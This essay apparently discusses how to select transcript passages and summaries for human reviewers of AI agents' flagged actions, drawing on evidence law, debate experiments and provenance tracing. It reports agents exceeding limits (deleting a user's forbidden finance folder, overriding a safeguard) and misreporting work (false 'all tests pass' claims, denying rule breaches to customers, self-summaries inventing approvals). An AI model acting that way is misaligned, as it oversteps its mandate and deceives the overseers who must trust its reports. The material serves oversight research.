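### How lawyers divide up a deposition

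In a deposition, a witness answers questions under oath before the trial and a reporter takes down every word. The transcript can run to hundreds of pages, and the jury will usually hear only some of them. Under the federal rules for civil cases, if one party introduces part of a deposition, the opposing party may require it to introduce other parts that in fairness should be considered too. The drafters of Rule 106 of the Federal Rules of Evidence took their wording from that rule.

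In practice, lawyers often settle which passages to use before anyone reads them aloud. One side designates the passages it wants by page and line. The other side responds with counter-designations, the passages it thinks the jury must hear with them, and may designate passages of its own. The judge rules on whatever they still dispute. The jury then hears a selection that both sides contributed to, and nobody has to interrupt the trial.

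A review packet could work much the same way. Like a deposition, an agent's transcript is a fixed written record with numbered parts, and the reviewer can wait until both selections are ready.

### An agent has no opponent to object for it

The law's test of scope suits transcripts well because it depends on meaning. A program that automatically adds the ten steps before and after a flagged action has not completed the excerpt in the legal sense. It could leave out essential context, such as permission the user gave two hundred steps earlier, and include steps that add nothing, even the one immediately before the action.

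Wigmore's exclusion of acts from the right to complete an excerpt suits agent transcripts badly. A flagged action is usually an act, such as a deletion, and it can mislead on its own because the same command may be authorised in one run and forbidden in another. An older New York proposal, the Field Code of 1850, fits better because it would have let a party ask about the whole of an act or conversation when the other side had proved part of it.

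The larger problem is that the rule depends on an opponent who knows the rest of the record, notices that the excerpt is misleading, and objects. If nobody objects properly, the protection can fail even in court.

*United States v. Velazquez Hernandez* (2026), a non-binding Tenth Circuit decision, involved a driver who had carried almost 17 kilograms of methamphetamine. He said a man had threatened to harm his mother if he refused. Prosecutors played a minute and a half of police video showing his reaction when officers found the drugs. His lawyer wanted the jury to see a 90-minute interview and a later part of the video, in which he cried and spoke of his fears for his mother.

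Hernandez's lawyer told the judge that the recordings were important but never mentioned Rule 106 or identified a false impression that they would correct. The Tenth Circuit held that Hernandez had forfeited the argument, which left only a much stricter form of review. It also found no error, because officers had already told the jury that Hernandez had cried and feared for his mother. The court explained that the rule exists to stop a party from misleading the jury and doesn't entitle anyone to present their best evidence.

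Hernandez corrected one distortion himself. A detective told the jury that Hernandez had said he didn't want his mother to know. Hernandez testified that the interpreter had got this wrong, and that he had said he didn't want anything bad to happen to her. He could do that because he was in the room and remembered the interview, but an agent whose run has ended can't. Someone could give the transcript to a new session of the same model and ask for an explanation, but that session would interpret the record like any other reader.

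No one automatically speaks for the people the agent may have harmed, either. A user whose files the agent deleted may not know about the review, and so may be unable to challenge an excerpt that makes the agent look innocent.

### A second selector

A developer could fill the gap with a second selector, either a person or a model. The first selector chooses an excerpt and writes down the verdict it seems to support. The second reads the full transcript and looks for the passages most likely to change that verdict, such as permissions and innocent explanations if the excerpt makes the agent look guilty, or limits and ignored warnings if it makes the agent look blameless. A defence lawyer looks only for material that helps the accused, and a selector who did the same would reduce false blame at the risk of more false clearance.

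The second selector should have to state which passage each addition affects and what false impression it corrects. Hernandez's lawyer failed to do this, and the requirement would also keep out material that only makes the agent look good or bad. The first selector should then be allowed to add missing context to these additions, since they can mislead too. The reviewer should receive both selections together, with the steps in the order they occurred, before forming a view.

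Someone told to find opposing passages will usually find some, whether or not they matter, so the second selector needs to be allowed to add nothing. But a reviewer shouldn't read much into an empty answer, particularly if both selectors run on the same model and may overlook the same things.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

Researchers have tested something close to this arrangement in experiments on AI debate. A judge chooses between two answers to a question about a text the judge can't read. Two debaters who can read it argue for opposite answers and quote from it. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which one adviser argues for a single answer, and researchers assign the wrong answer half the time. A review packet is rather like consultancy if it comes from one selector, and more like debate if it comes from two opposed selectors.

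In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had people judge questions about short stories. When the debaters were people, judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. The difference was only modestly significant (p = 0.04), and the comparison was not perfectly controlled because the researchers added consultancy partway through. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that many of the errors in human consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Letting a second party select evidence is supposed to prevent this kind of error.

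Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges reached 88% accuracy and model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without help. Software marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the story word for word, and the instructions warned judges not to trust unverified quotations.

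Debate seems to help most when the judge lacks the text. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) also tested debate on subjects such as mathematics and coding, where no passage was hidden. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy on those subjects, and attributes the gains in the story experiments to debaters bringing hidden evidence to the judge's attention. This is fairly encouraging for someone reviewing an agent's transcript, since missing passages are the main difficulty.

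*Confirmation bias* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. In the paper's own study, showing people arguments for both answers gave no overall advantage, although it did help when the AI system's answer was wrong. If that pattern holds for transcripts, a second selector would be most useful when the first has chosen badly, and might add little or even distract the reviewer when the first has chosen well.

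*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested different judges with the same debater and measured how much each judge already knew about the topics. People corrected their mistakes through the debate, but weaker models did not. This is a reason to leave the final verdict to a person, even if models choose the passages.

According to the same paper, experiments with hidden texts and verified quotations give debaters only one kind of advantage over the judge, which limits what the results can show about debate in general. This limitation matters less here, because a reviewer who hasn't read the transcript is at the same disadvantage as the judge.

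Other differences do weaken the comparison. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge started out nearly neutral, giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. A reviewer who knows that a monitor flagged an action probably doesn't start out neutral. The debaters also had only a short story to search, while a selector may have to search thousands of steps. Finally, each debate question had a correct answer, but a reviewer may have to conclude that the record is not enough to judge the action.

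Exact matching also solves only part of the problem. It catches a selector who invents a quotation, but it would still verify a misleading excerpt such as "the gun was mine", because those words do appear in the original.

### Completing the deleted-folder excerpt

In the deleted-folder case, suppose the first selector sends the reviewer the opening request, the permission at step 9 and the deletion at step 212. This excerpt supports the verdict that the agent acted acceptably. Every passage is genuine, but the excerpt gives a false impression of what the user had permitted and what the folder contained.

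The second selector should add both step 57, where the user put finance files off limits, and step 188, where the listing showed finance backups in the folder. Neither step changes the verdict alone, so a model that scored passages one at a time by their effect on the verdict might discard both. It would have to test combinations of passages, or at least search again after each addition for anything that qualifies the new passage.

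The broad and narrow standards agree about those steps but disagree about some other passages. The table adds two invented passages to the case. At step 40 the agent promises to work carefully, and at step 120 it cleans up a different folder without trouble.

| Passage | What it would change | Narrow standard | Broad standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 57 and 188 together | The permission did not cover everything in the folder | Add | Add |
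| Step 230, the restoration | The loss was brief | Add if the excerpt suggests that the files stayed lost | Add |
| Step 40, a promise to be careful | It conflicts with carelessness but does not alter what happened at step 212 | Leave out | Probably add |
| Step 120, another folder cleaned up properly | It makes the agent look generally reliable | Leave out | Probably add |

The narrow standard seems the better default for these additions. Like Williston's remarks about his own children, the promise and the successful clean-up concern the same general subject and might create sympathy, but they do not explain the deletion. Leaving them out also keeps the packet short.

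Step 230 is a harder case because it has no bearing on whether the agent broke the user's limit, but a reviewer who also has to judge the harm would be badly misled without it. The selector therefore has to apply the narrow test separately to each question the reviewer must answer.

A reviewer may also need a passage for reasons other than completeness. If the promise at step 40 had mentioned finance files, the reviewer would need it as evidence that the agent knew about the user's limit. The Supreme Court similarly relied on ordinary relevance when it considered Rainey's letter.

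The distinction courts draw between context and truth is also useful here. The listing at step 188 shows what information the agent had, even if the listing was out of date. The agent's message at step 230 that it had restored the files reduces the harm only if it is true, so the selector should add the tool result that confirms the restoration.

If the first selector had instead sent only steps 212 and 230, the second would need to add step 9 as well as steps 57 and 188 to show which part of the deletion the user had allowed and which was forbidden.

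All of this assumes that the second selector reads the entire transcript. Even a person can read 340 steps, but a run of many thousands may be too long to read in full. Someone then has to decide how far back to search, much as US courts had to decide in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025) how much of the time before a police shooting to consider.

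## How far back the reviewer should look

The simplest rule is a fixed window, which gives the reviewer the same number of steps on either side of every flagged action. It takes little effort to apply, and nobody can bias the excerpt towards a verdict, because nobody picks the passages. The neighbouring steps are also often useful because they tend to contain the agent's stated reason for the action and its immediate result.

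In the deleted-folder case, a window of 20 steps either side of step 212 runs from step 192 to step 232. It includes the restoration at step 230 but misses the permission at step 9, the ban on touching finance files at step 57, and the listing at step 188, four steps before the window starts. The reviewer sees a deletion and an admission of error, but not what the user had allowed or what the folder contained.

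Widening the window is of limited help. A window of 24 steps on either side includes the listing, but reaching step 57 takes 155 steps and reaching step 9 takes 203. At 203, the window covers 332 of the 340 steps and could still leave out the opening request. A width tuned to this run would also be wrong for the next one, because the distance between a permission and an action depends on when the user gave the permission.

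### Two seconds on a doorsill

Some American courts used an extreme version of the fixed window to judge police shootings, looking only at the moment when the officer perceived a threat. The Supreme Court ended the practice in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025).

On 28 April 2016, Roberto Felix, an officer patrolling a highway outside Houston, stopped a car with outstanding toll violations. The driver, Ashtian Barnes, said that he didn't have his licence with him and that the car was a rental in his girlfriend's name. He rummaged through some papers. Felix told him several times to stop "digging around" and said he smelled marijuana. Barnes said there might be some identification in the boot, opened it from his seat and switched off the engine. This all took less than two minutes.

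Felix then told Barnes to get out. Barnes opened the door but turned the ignition back on, and as the car began to move, Felix jumped onto the doorsill with his gun drawn. He shouted twice at Barnes not to move. He then fired two shots into the car with his head above the roof and no view of the inside. Barnes managed to stop the car but was dead by the time other officers arrived. Felix fired the first shot two seconds after stepping onto the doorsill.

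Barnes's mother sued. Precedent allowed the trial court to consider only those two seconds, in which an officer clinging to a moving car could reasonably fear serious harm. The court could not consider Felix's decision to jump onto the car, though it acknowledged that a fuller examination might have helped. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the ruling because the same precedent bound it. Judge Patrick Higginbotham wrote the appeals court's opinion and a separate one criticising the rule. He wrote that he would have found the shooting unreasonable if he could have considered everything that led up to it.

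The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the two-second frame on 15 May 2025. It held that the inquiry into a use of force "has no time limit", and that a court wearing "chronological blinders" cannot weigh all the circumstances. The last moment will often matter most, since the court is judging the officer's choice at that moment. But earlier events affect how a reasonable officer would have understood that moment. They can make an ambiguous movement look either threatening or innocent, so considering them may help either side.

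The Court illustrated this with an earlier case, in which police shot a driver whose car had almost stopped. The driver had spent more than five minutes fleeing, at times at over 100 miles an hour, and was still spinning his wheels and reversing. A reasonable officer would have concluded that he meant to drive off again, though someone who looked only at the moment when the car had almost stopped might have thought the chase was over.

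Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the ruling but wrote separately, joined by three other justices, to stress the dangers of traffic stops. When a driver pulls away, he wrote, an officer can let the car go, chase it, shoot at the tyres or jump on. Each could get someone killed, and the officer has seconds to choose. Kavanaugh warned judges against picking apart such a choice at leisure and in hindsight.

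When the case returned to the appeals court, Higginbotham (2025), in *Barnes v. Felix*, considered the whole stop and ruled for Felix again. He now counted the rummaging, the smell of marijuana and the refusal to get out as reasons to think Barnes was dangerous. He relied heavily on Kavanaugh's opinion. He quoted his own earlier plea for a full review, but did not mention that he had said such a review would lead him to the opposite conclusion. In February 2026, Barnes's mother asked the Supreme Court to take the case a second time (Fomby and Fomby (2026), *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*).

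So a wider view may not change the result, and one judge can interpret the same two minutes either way. This is a reason to doubt that a longer window alone would make verdicts on agents consistent. Two minutes is still better than two seconds, because the reviewer and anyone who disagrees can at least argue about the same events.

The Supreme Court left open whether an officer's own earlier mistake counts against him if it created the danger. Agents can raise a similar problem. Suppose an agent breaks a configuration file, then overrides a safeguard to repair the damage before a deadline. If the reviewer sees only the part of the transcript after the first mistake, the override looks forced on the agent. The reviewer should see the mistake, however much blame they assign to it.

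### What the actor knew at the time

A longer window also shows the reviewer things the agent could not have known when it acted. US courts have a rule for this problem in police cases, from the 1989 Supreme Court decision *Graham v. Connor* (reproduced by FindLaw).

Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, felt an insulin reaction coming on and asked a friend to drive him to a shop for orange juice. He saw a queue, hurried out and asked to go to another friend's house instead. A police officer named Connor, who had seen only a man rushing in and out of a shop, stopped the car. The friend explained that Graham was having a "sugar reaction". More officers arrived, and one of them decided Graham was drunk. The officers handcuffed him, threw him headfirst into a police car and refused to let him have the orange juice that someone brought. He had a broken foot and other injuries. The officers drove him home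 once they learned nothing had happened in the shop.

The Court held that judges must assess force from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, without using hindsight or considering the officer's motives, and sent the case back for the lower court to apply that standard. The standard protects an officer who makes a reasonable mistake much more than one who ignores an explanation, because what the friend said was part of the scene whether or not the officers believed it.

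A reviewer can apply the same division to a transcript. Steps before the flagged action help show what the agent could have known, if the software hadn't already compacted them out of the agent's context. Later steps can show what the action did and how much harm followed, but they can't show that the agent should have foreseen it. In the folder case, the packet should include the restoration at step 230 and clearly mark that it came after the deletion. Otherwise the reviewer may judge the decision by how it turned out, which psychologists call outcome bias.

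The Barnes case includes material that needs such a mark. In a footnote, Higginbotham mentions that investigators found a loaded handgun under the driver's seat. The handgun makes Barnes seem more dangerous, but Felix had not seen it, so under *Graham* it cannot help justify the shots.

The allowance for split-second decisions applies less well to AI agents, because most of them don't have to act that quickly. An agent about to delete a folder can usually list its contents again or ask the user, and a reviewer may fairly expect it to do so.

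### The whole record, or the parts someone cites

US courts must look much more widely when they review decisions by government agencies. In the Supreme Court's *Universal Camera Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1951), the board had ordered a company to reinstate a worker after finding that the company had dismissed him for giving testimony. Courts had to accept the board's findings if "substantial evidence" supported them. Some courts had come to assume that they could stop looking once they had found enough evidence on the board's side.

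Congress responded in 1946 and 1947 by requiring courts to consider the whole record. The Supreme Court said that a judge weighing the evidence for a decision must also consider "whatever in the record fairly detracts from its weight". But the judge can't overrule the board merely for choosing the other of two reasonable views.

A reviewer of agents can easily fall into the old habit of judging an action only by the evidence against it. When a monitor flags a deletion and attaches the steps that made it suspicious, those steps may well support a verdict of wrongdoing if the reviewer considers nothing else.

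The Court also had to decide whether the record included a report by the board's own examiner, who had heard the witnesses and recommended dismissing the complaint. The board had rejected the report, and the appeals court thought it therefore could not consider it. The Supreme Court disagreed and sent the case back. A model judge that has read the full transcript is somewhat like the examiner, and its dissent could alert a reviewer to something missing from the packet. To avoid the bias that Lim and Neo guarded against, the reviewer could record a first view before seeing the dissent.

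A court that must review the "whole record" does not necessarily have to read all of it. *Scope of review* in the United States Code (2011) requires a court to review "the whole record or those parts of it cited by a party", so a judge with a record of many thousands of pages can rely on opposing lawyers to point to the parts that matter. Like the right to complete a misleading excerpt, this depends on opponents who know the record. If a developer copied the phrase into a review policy without assigning anyone to cite parts of the transcript, reviewers could comply by reading only the monitor's selection.

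### Tracing the flagged action backwards

One way to select passages for the reviewer's packet is to take a dependency slice, a technique from computer science. The slice includes every earlier step whose output the flagged action used, along with any steps that those steps used in turn, however far back they are.

The idea comes from program slicing, a debugging method that the computer scientist Mark Weiser developed around 1980. A programmer who finds a wrong value keeps only the statements that could have affected it. *GRADE* (2026), which represents agent runs as graphs, cites a 1990 paper by Agrawal and Horgan on dynamic slicing. A dynamic slice covers what affected the value in one particular run, so it is a closer model for an agent's transcript than Weiser's original method.

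In 2003, security researchers applied similar reasoning to break-ins. Their software logged events such as one program starting another, or a program reading or writing a file. An investigator then chose a sign of trouble, such as an altered file, and traced it backwards:

1. Put the altered file in the slice, and give it a deadline, which is the time by which the investigator knows that something had gone wrong with it.
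2. Read the log from the latest event to the earliest.
3. At each event, check whether it affected anything already in the slice before that item's deadline.
4. If it did, add the program or file that caused the effect, and make the time of the event its deadline. If it didn't, skip the event.
5. Carry on to the start of the log.

The deadlines exclude events that came too late to matter. Suppose an agent reads a settings file at step 50 and uses it to write a report at step 55. A trace from the report should include an edit to the file at step 40 but not one at step 60.

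The method can greatly shorten a log. In March 2003, an intruder broke into a decoy computer through its web server and downloaded a package of attack tools. One of the researchers later noticed the package and ran it out of curiosity, and it replaced several system programs, including the one that handles logins. The day's log held 1,204,166 events. Tracing back from the altered login program left 9,825, and further filtering left 28, which still linked the altered program to the original break-in across separate login sessions.

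In 2019, Hassan, Guo and colleagues presented *NoDoze*, which uses such graphs to help analysts who have more security alerts than they can investigate. It builds a dependency graph for each alert, scores how unusual its parts are given the organisation's history, and spreads the scores along the links to rank the alert. On 364 alerts, *NoDoze* cut false alarms by 86% and saved analysts more than 90 hours. Its graphs of genuine attacks were about a hundredth the size of those from older tools, and Hassan and colleagues report that these smaller graphs kept the information an investigator needs.

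That is encouraging for anyone who triages flags, but how unusual an action is doesn't show whether it was allowed. An agent may delete a production database only once, on explicit instructions, and may break a user's rule about finance files with a command it runs every day. A score based on rarity would probably rank the authorized deletion as more suspicious than the rule violation.

### Graphs of agent runs

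An ordinary transcript gives the order of events but doesn't record which earlier steps each step relied on. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) makes this point, and several recent systems try to recover those dependencies.

*AgentTrace* (2026) links consecutive actions by the same agent, messages sent by one agent and received by another, and actions that produce data with actions that use it. It finds the data links by tracking references to variables. *AgentTrails* (2026) links tool calls to their input and output files and values. A language model can then suggest changes to the resulting graph, but the exact links stay distinguishable from the inferred ones. *DeFA* (2026) starts with links that follow from the conventions of the agent software, such as the link between a tool request and its result, then has a model infer others from the meaning of the steps.

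A reviewer should also be able to see why each step is in the packet. The reviewer can check the connection if the step's output appears word for word in the flagged command, but a link that a model inferred is only a suggestion about where to look.

Several of these systems were designed to explain why a run failed, not to decide whether the agent overstepped. *AgentTrace* looks for the earliest decision whose correction would have prevented the error. *GraphTracer* (2025) counts a step as a root cause if correcting its information would remove the failure, and warns that relying on the order of events confuses where a failure appears with where it began. In the folder case, the user's permission at step 9 might count as a root cause by this kind of test, because without it the agent would perhaps have left the folder alone. But the user did nothing wrong by giving permission. The root cause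 is therefore useful to include in the packet, but the reviewer still has to decide whether the agent overstepped.

### The slice of the deleted folder

Suppose the tracing software can match file paths exactly and treats the user's messages as possible sources. The delete command at step 212 contains one value from elsewhere, the staging folder's path.

Working backward, the trace skips steps 211 to 189, which don't mention the folder. It includes step 188, where the listing printed the folder's path. It leaves out step 120, where the agent cleaned up a different folder, and the ban at step 57, where the user named finance files and not the staging folder. It also leaves out the promise at step 40 to be careful, which has no link to the folder. It includes the message at step 9, where the user named the folder while giving permission, but not the opening request, which was only about disk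 space.

The slice consists of steps 9, 188 and 212. It includes the listing that fell just outside the 20-step window and the permission from 203 steps back, but it still leads to the wrong verdict. The reviewer reads that the user allowed the agent to delete old backups in the folder, that the folder held backups, some of them financial, and that the agent deleted the folder. Without step 57, the deletion looks acceptable.

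A backward trace also misses the restoration at step 230, because the restoration came after the deletion. Investigators of break-ins find later events with a forward trace, which starts from whatever the action changed and collects the later steps that affected it or depended on it. In this run, a forward trace would include the restoration and should also include the tool result that shows whether it worked.

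### When everything is connected

A slice can also grow to include almost the whole run. In the 2003 break-in, much of the clutter came from a few files that many programs used. Each command-line session, for instance, read a history file when it opened and wrote to it when it closed. This made every session depend on all the earlier ones, though that dependence was of almost no use to the investigators.

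Agents often keep a to-do list or notes file that works the same way. If the agent reads the file before each action and updates it afterwards, a backward trace from any action passes through the file to nearly every earlier step. *AgentTrace* also links consecutive actions, so in a run with a single agent, a simple backward trace would lead from step 212 through all 211 steps before it.

The 2003 researchers dealt with this by ignoring the worst sources of the problem, and they accepted that a filter might occasionally remove a vital link. They also left out weak influences, such as what a program learns by listing a folder's contents, since a program that listed a shared folder would otherwise depend on every program that had ever put a file there. This made sense for break-ins, because an attacker can do little with a file name alone. For an agent, the same filters could remove the evidence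 a reviewer most needs. The most important evidence against the agent in the folder case is a directory listing, and an agent may have recorded the user's ban on touching finance files in its notes file.

### Influence through the text the model reads

The larger difficulty is that the log doesn't record which sentences influenced an agent's action. A conventional program's log can record that it read a settings file, but a language model takes in all the text in its context each time it produces an output. A remark by the user at step 30 may have shaped the deletion at step 212 even if none of its words appear in the command.

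Software that builds a slice has two simple options, both bad. It can assume that everything the model could read affected the action, but then the slice is nearly the whole transcript. Or it can count only exact matches, as in the folder case, and miss anything that influenced the agent by its meaning. Compaction makes the first option worse, because anything that depends on a summary might depend on any of the steps it covers.

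The inferred links in *DeFA* and *AgentTrails* fall between these extremes, but a model that infers links can miss real ones or add false ones. A developer could instead delete a passage, rerun the agent and see whether it still takes the flagged action. That would be more direct evidence, but because models vary from run to run, the developer would have to repeat the test many times for each passage, and a long run has hundreds of passages.

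Better tracing would not solve the problem at step 57, however. A slice collects what influenced an action, and the complaint here is that the user's ban apparently did not influence the agent's action. If the ban had no effect at all, even a perfect record of causes would correctly omit it. To judge whether the agent kept to its mandate, a reviewer needs to see the instructions that should have affected the action as well as those that did.

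### Passages that go in every time

For that reason, the packet should always include the task, the permissions and any later limits, even if they are far from the flag or a trace misses them. This is fairly easy in most transcripts because the software labels the user's messages and often the approvals, so a program can copy them all without guessing which are relevant. A user may write a dozen messages in a run of several hundred steps, which adds a page or two. The operator's standing rules can be much longer, so the packet could include just the clauses relevant to the action and a link to the rest.

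The packet should give the step number of each instruction, because an instruction given at step 250 could not have forbidden or authorized a deletion at step 212. For limits stated before the action, the packet should also show whether compaction had replaced them with a summary by the time the agent acted and, if so, whether the summary included them.

The table applies each rule to the folder case.

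| Rule | Key passages the reviewer gets | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps either side | Steps 212 and 230 | Not enough to judge, or blame based on the agent's admission |
| 24 steps either side | Steps 188, 212 and 230 | Wrongdoing, but for deleting a folder that nobody seems to have offered |
| Backward slice from exact links | Steps 9, 188 and 212 | Acceptable, which is a false clearance |
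| Backward and forward slices, plus all instructions | The opening request and steps 9, 57, 188, 212 and 230 | A breach of a stated limit, probably an oversight, with little lasting harm |

The last rule works well here partly because the example is simple. Some limits are unlabeled and can appear in a tool result, such as a project file that forbids certain edits or a colleague's email that the agent opened, and finding these requires a search by meaning. An agent that hands work to a sub-agent also may not pass on the user's limit. The reviewer then needs both the user's words and the instructions the sub-agent received, since the sub-agent may have followed every instruction it was given.

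Recording more links also means storing more data, and *GRADE* warns that detailed logs of files, databases and tool results can contain sensitive material from the task. It advises operators to keep such logs small and restrict who can read them.

A few steps on either side of the flag are still worth including, because they show what the agent was doing at the time and take little time to read. In the folder case, the reviewer could read the whole packet in a few minutes. In a run as long as the one Pilditch and colleagues analysed, even a good selection could fill hundreds of pages, and the reviewer would probably have to rely on a summary of some of it.

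## Summaries in place of the transcript

A summary lets a reviewer get through a long run in minutes, but the reviewer then depends on whoever wrote it. The agent writes a self-report at the end of the run, and a second model can write a separate summary from the transcript. The agent may describe what it meant to do rather than what it did, and the second model may misread or skip a step. Some tools link each statement in a summary to the step it came from, which makes errors easier to catch but doesn't show what the summary leaves out.

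In the deleted-folder case, a model might write: "The user allowed the agent to delete old backups in the staging folder. The agent deleted the folder, realised that this had removed finance files, and restored them." Both sentences are true, and links to steps 9, 212 and 230 would confirm them. But the summary omits the ban at step 57, so the agent's breach of a stated limit looks like a mistake made within its permission.

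### How much agents' own reports leave out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured what self-reports contain, using 5,851 sessions between developers and coding agents. They treated the agent's final message in each session as its report and matched each claim in it to at most one tool call in the log. Omission, the share of tool calls that no claim matched, averaged 90.6% across the 5,115 sessions with both a report and a log, so the reports mentioned about 9% of what the agents did.

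That figure mostly shows that the reports were short. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. The matching rule counts each claim as one action, though "I updated the tests" can fairly describe ten edits, so even a perfect report of that length would cover only about 7% of the actions. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a thin report is not much of a warning sign for reviewers.

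For a second measure, recoverability, a model read only the self-report and listed the types of action the report implied, such as reading, writing or running a command. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich then compared that list with the log. The average score was 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match. Short reports score badly on this measure too, but the result still means that a reader can't work out from the report how the agent did the job.

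Another test measured whether reports drift towards a plan the agent has abandoned. The plan, the log and the report were each reduced to a sequence of action types. The score is the share of the report's sequence that appears in the same order in the plan, minus the share that appears in the same order in the log. If three of a report's four actions match the plan and two match the log, the score is 0.75 minus 0.5, or 0.25. A positive score means the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

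The median score across 2,327 sessions was zero, so reports were not generally closer to the plan than to the log. But the score rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a rank correlation of 0.55, and when the departure was largest, the typical report was closer to the plan. Some of that rise follows from how the score is calculated. If the agent carried out every planned step in order, anything in the report that fits the plan also fits the log, so the score can't be positive. The calculation doesn't force the score to be positive when the departure is large, so reports probably do drift toward the plan. But this drift concerns only the order and type of actions, and doesn't show that the reports were false.

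In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested which facts a reader could recover, a measure closer to what a reviewer needs. They had agents work on 37 issues in open-source Python software, then asked a model 4,799 questions about the runs, on topics such as failed checks and remaining risks. The model scored 92.7% with the full record and 52.0% with only the agent's reports to the user. In one run, the agent had worked out that changing a password could cause a server error for some users on their other devices, but its reports did not convey this.

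The reports often mentioned the relevant event without enough detail to answer the question. Two human annotators attributed 55% and 59% of the missing information to this lack of detail. When Xu and colleagues added a bare mention of a fact to a report, the scores did not improve. Adding the evidence itself raised scores by 19 points over the bare mention, although the researchers knew the answers when they chose the evidence. So a packet with only a note like "the user gave instructions about finance files" would be of little use to the reviewer, who needs the user's words and the step number.

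A summary can be better without being longer. When a model rewrote reports from the full record at about the same total length, the new versions scored roughly eight points higher than the originals, but the reader still missed about a quarter of the answers.

### Claims that the log does not support

Some self-reports are also wrong. In one session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked by hand, the agent wrote "All tests pass", but it had searched the text of the test files without running them. Another agent reported creating a pull request, a proposal to merge code, but its log contained no command to create one. A third said it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the code, but it had only checked their status.

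Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, estimated how common such claims are. One author compared 435 reports from the same collection of sessions with the record preceding each one, and another verified the labels. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%).

In a separate set of 339 claims that agents retracted after a user challenged them, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved. The agents had often done real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of an older version. A reviewer who only confirmed that the tests and the health check existed would have accepted both reports.

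A self-report can even deny the flagged action. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested agents on rules of conduct for banks and found 287 episodes in which an agent broke a rule. In 26% of them, two model judges agreed that the agent's message to the customer denied what it had just done. Typically, the agent carried out a withdrawal after the deadline and then told the customer that the withdrawal period had expired, so a reviewer who read only the messages would have recorded a correct refusal.

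Blatant false reports may be rarer in ordinary coding. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 agent set-ups small coding jobs with a tempting shortcut and ran each set-up 12 times. Most set-ups had no runs in which they took the shortcut and reported the job as done, and two set-ups had two such runs each. The jobs had one-line instructions, and the test looked for only one conspicuous kind of false report, so smaller errors could still be much more common in long sessions.

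### The notes an agent leaves for itself

When the software compacts a long run, the agent continues from a summary it wrote itself. A reviewer who sees that summary in the transcript may take it for a record of what the user allowed. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) tested two small models on synthetic tasks and compared their summaries with a list of the permissions actually in force. On new tasks, 0.1% of the first model's summaries and 1.3% of the second's described an action as approved when it wasn't. Invented restrictions appeared in 1.2% of the first model's summaries and 2.4% of the second's. These figures are probably underestimates, because the AI readers that confirmed the errors saw only summaries that a rule-based filter had flagged.

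In one run, Ben Mehta approved a change at step 1 and withdrew his approval at step 3. The agent's summary wrongly recorded a conditional approval, and the agent made the change in two of four reruns. It never did so when Chu replaced the false sentence with neutral text. Across two sets of reruns, neutral text cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 of 120 runs. In a later set, the drop was smaller, from 17 to 11 of 48.

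A reviewer of such a run needs the original messages, not the summary, to establish what the user permitted. The summary is still good evidence of what the agent could have known, because after compaction the agent may have had nothing else to read. An agent that acts on a false approval in its own notes has exceeded its permission, but it may have had no way to notice. Factual errors in a summary also persist. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes a run in which a summary recorded a wrong payment total for one person, and the agent used it in its final sum.

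### Asking another model

A second model checking work it didn't do may still accept too many claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a model to decide whether the log supported claims that simple matching rules could not classify. They judged 99 of these claims by hand, without seeing the model's verdicts. The model accepted 67% of the claims and the human coder accepted 36%. The model accepted 37 claims that the human coder rejected, and rejected only seven that the coder accepted. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reported the failure and drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts.

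The sample left out the claims that were easiest to match, so the 36% is not an estimate for self-reports in general. The leniency is still a serious problem for machine summaries. A model that summarises an agent's conduct must repeatedly decide whether the agent did what it said it did. If the model accepts the agent's claims when the evidence is unclear, its summary presents them to the reviewer as an outside account.

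Newer models do better, especially with guidance. Yang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a self-report and the record behind it, and asked whether any claims were unfaithful. It found 60% of the claims that the researchers had marked as unfaithful. A detector that used the same model to work through a list of common kinds of misreporting found 87%, and 91% of its detections were correct. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may share some of the detector's errors.

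Another approach is to control how the model writes the summary. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) split the user's goal into separate requirements. At each step, a model makes a provisional judgment about whether the agent acted as if a requirement was settled and what evidence the agent had, citing a passage for each. Ordinary code then discards citations that don't lead to a suitable passage and marks places where the agent's behaviour and the evidence disagree. Finally, a model writes the narrative and may use only the checked report.

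To test this, human annotators worked through 32 runs and filled in the same kind of report by hand. The score was the share of entries that matched theirs, with any discrepancy counted as an error. For one type of agent, the checked reports scored 0.90, while reports that the same model wrote in a single attempt scored 0.08. For the other two types, the checked reports scored 0.84 and 0.64. The gap between checked and single-attempt reports may partly reflect the use of a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and a stronger model might narrow it without help. When asked to explain runs directly in prose, the model produced nothing usable for 99 of 548 runs, even with 20 attempts at each, in some cases because the record was too long for it.

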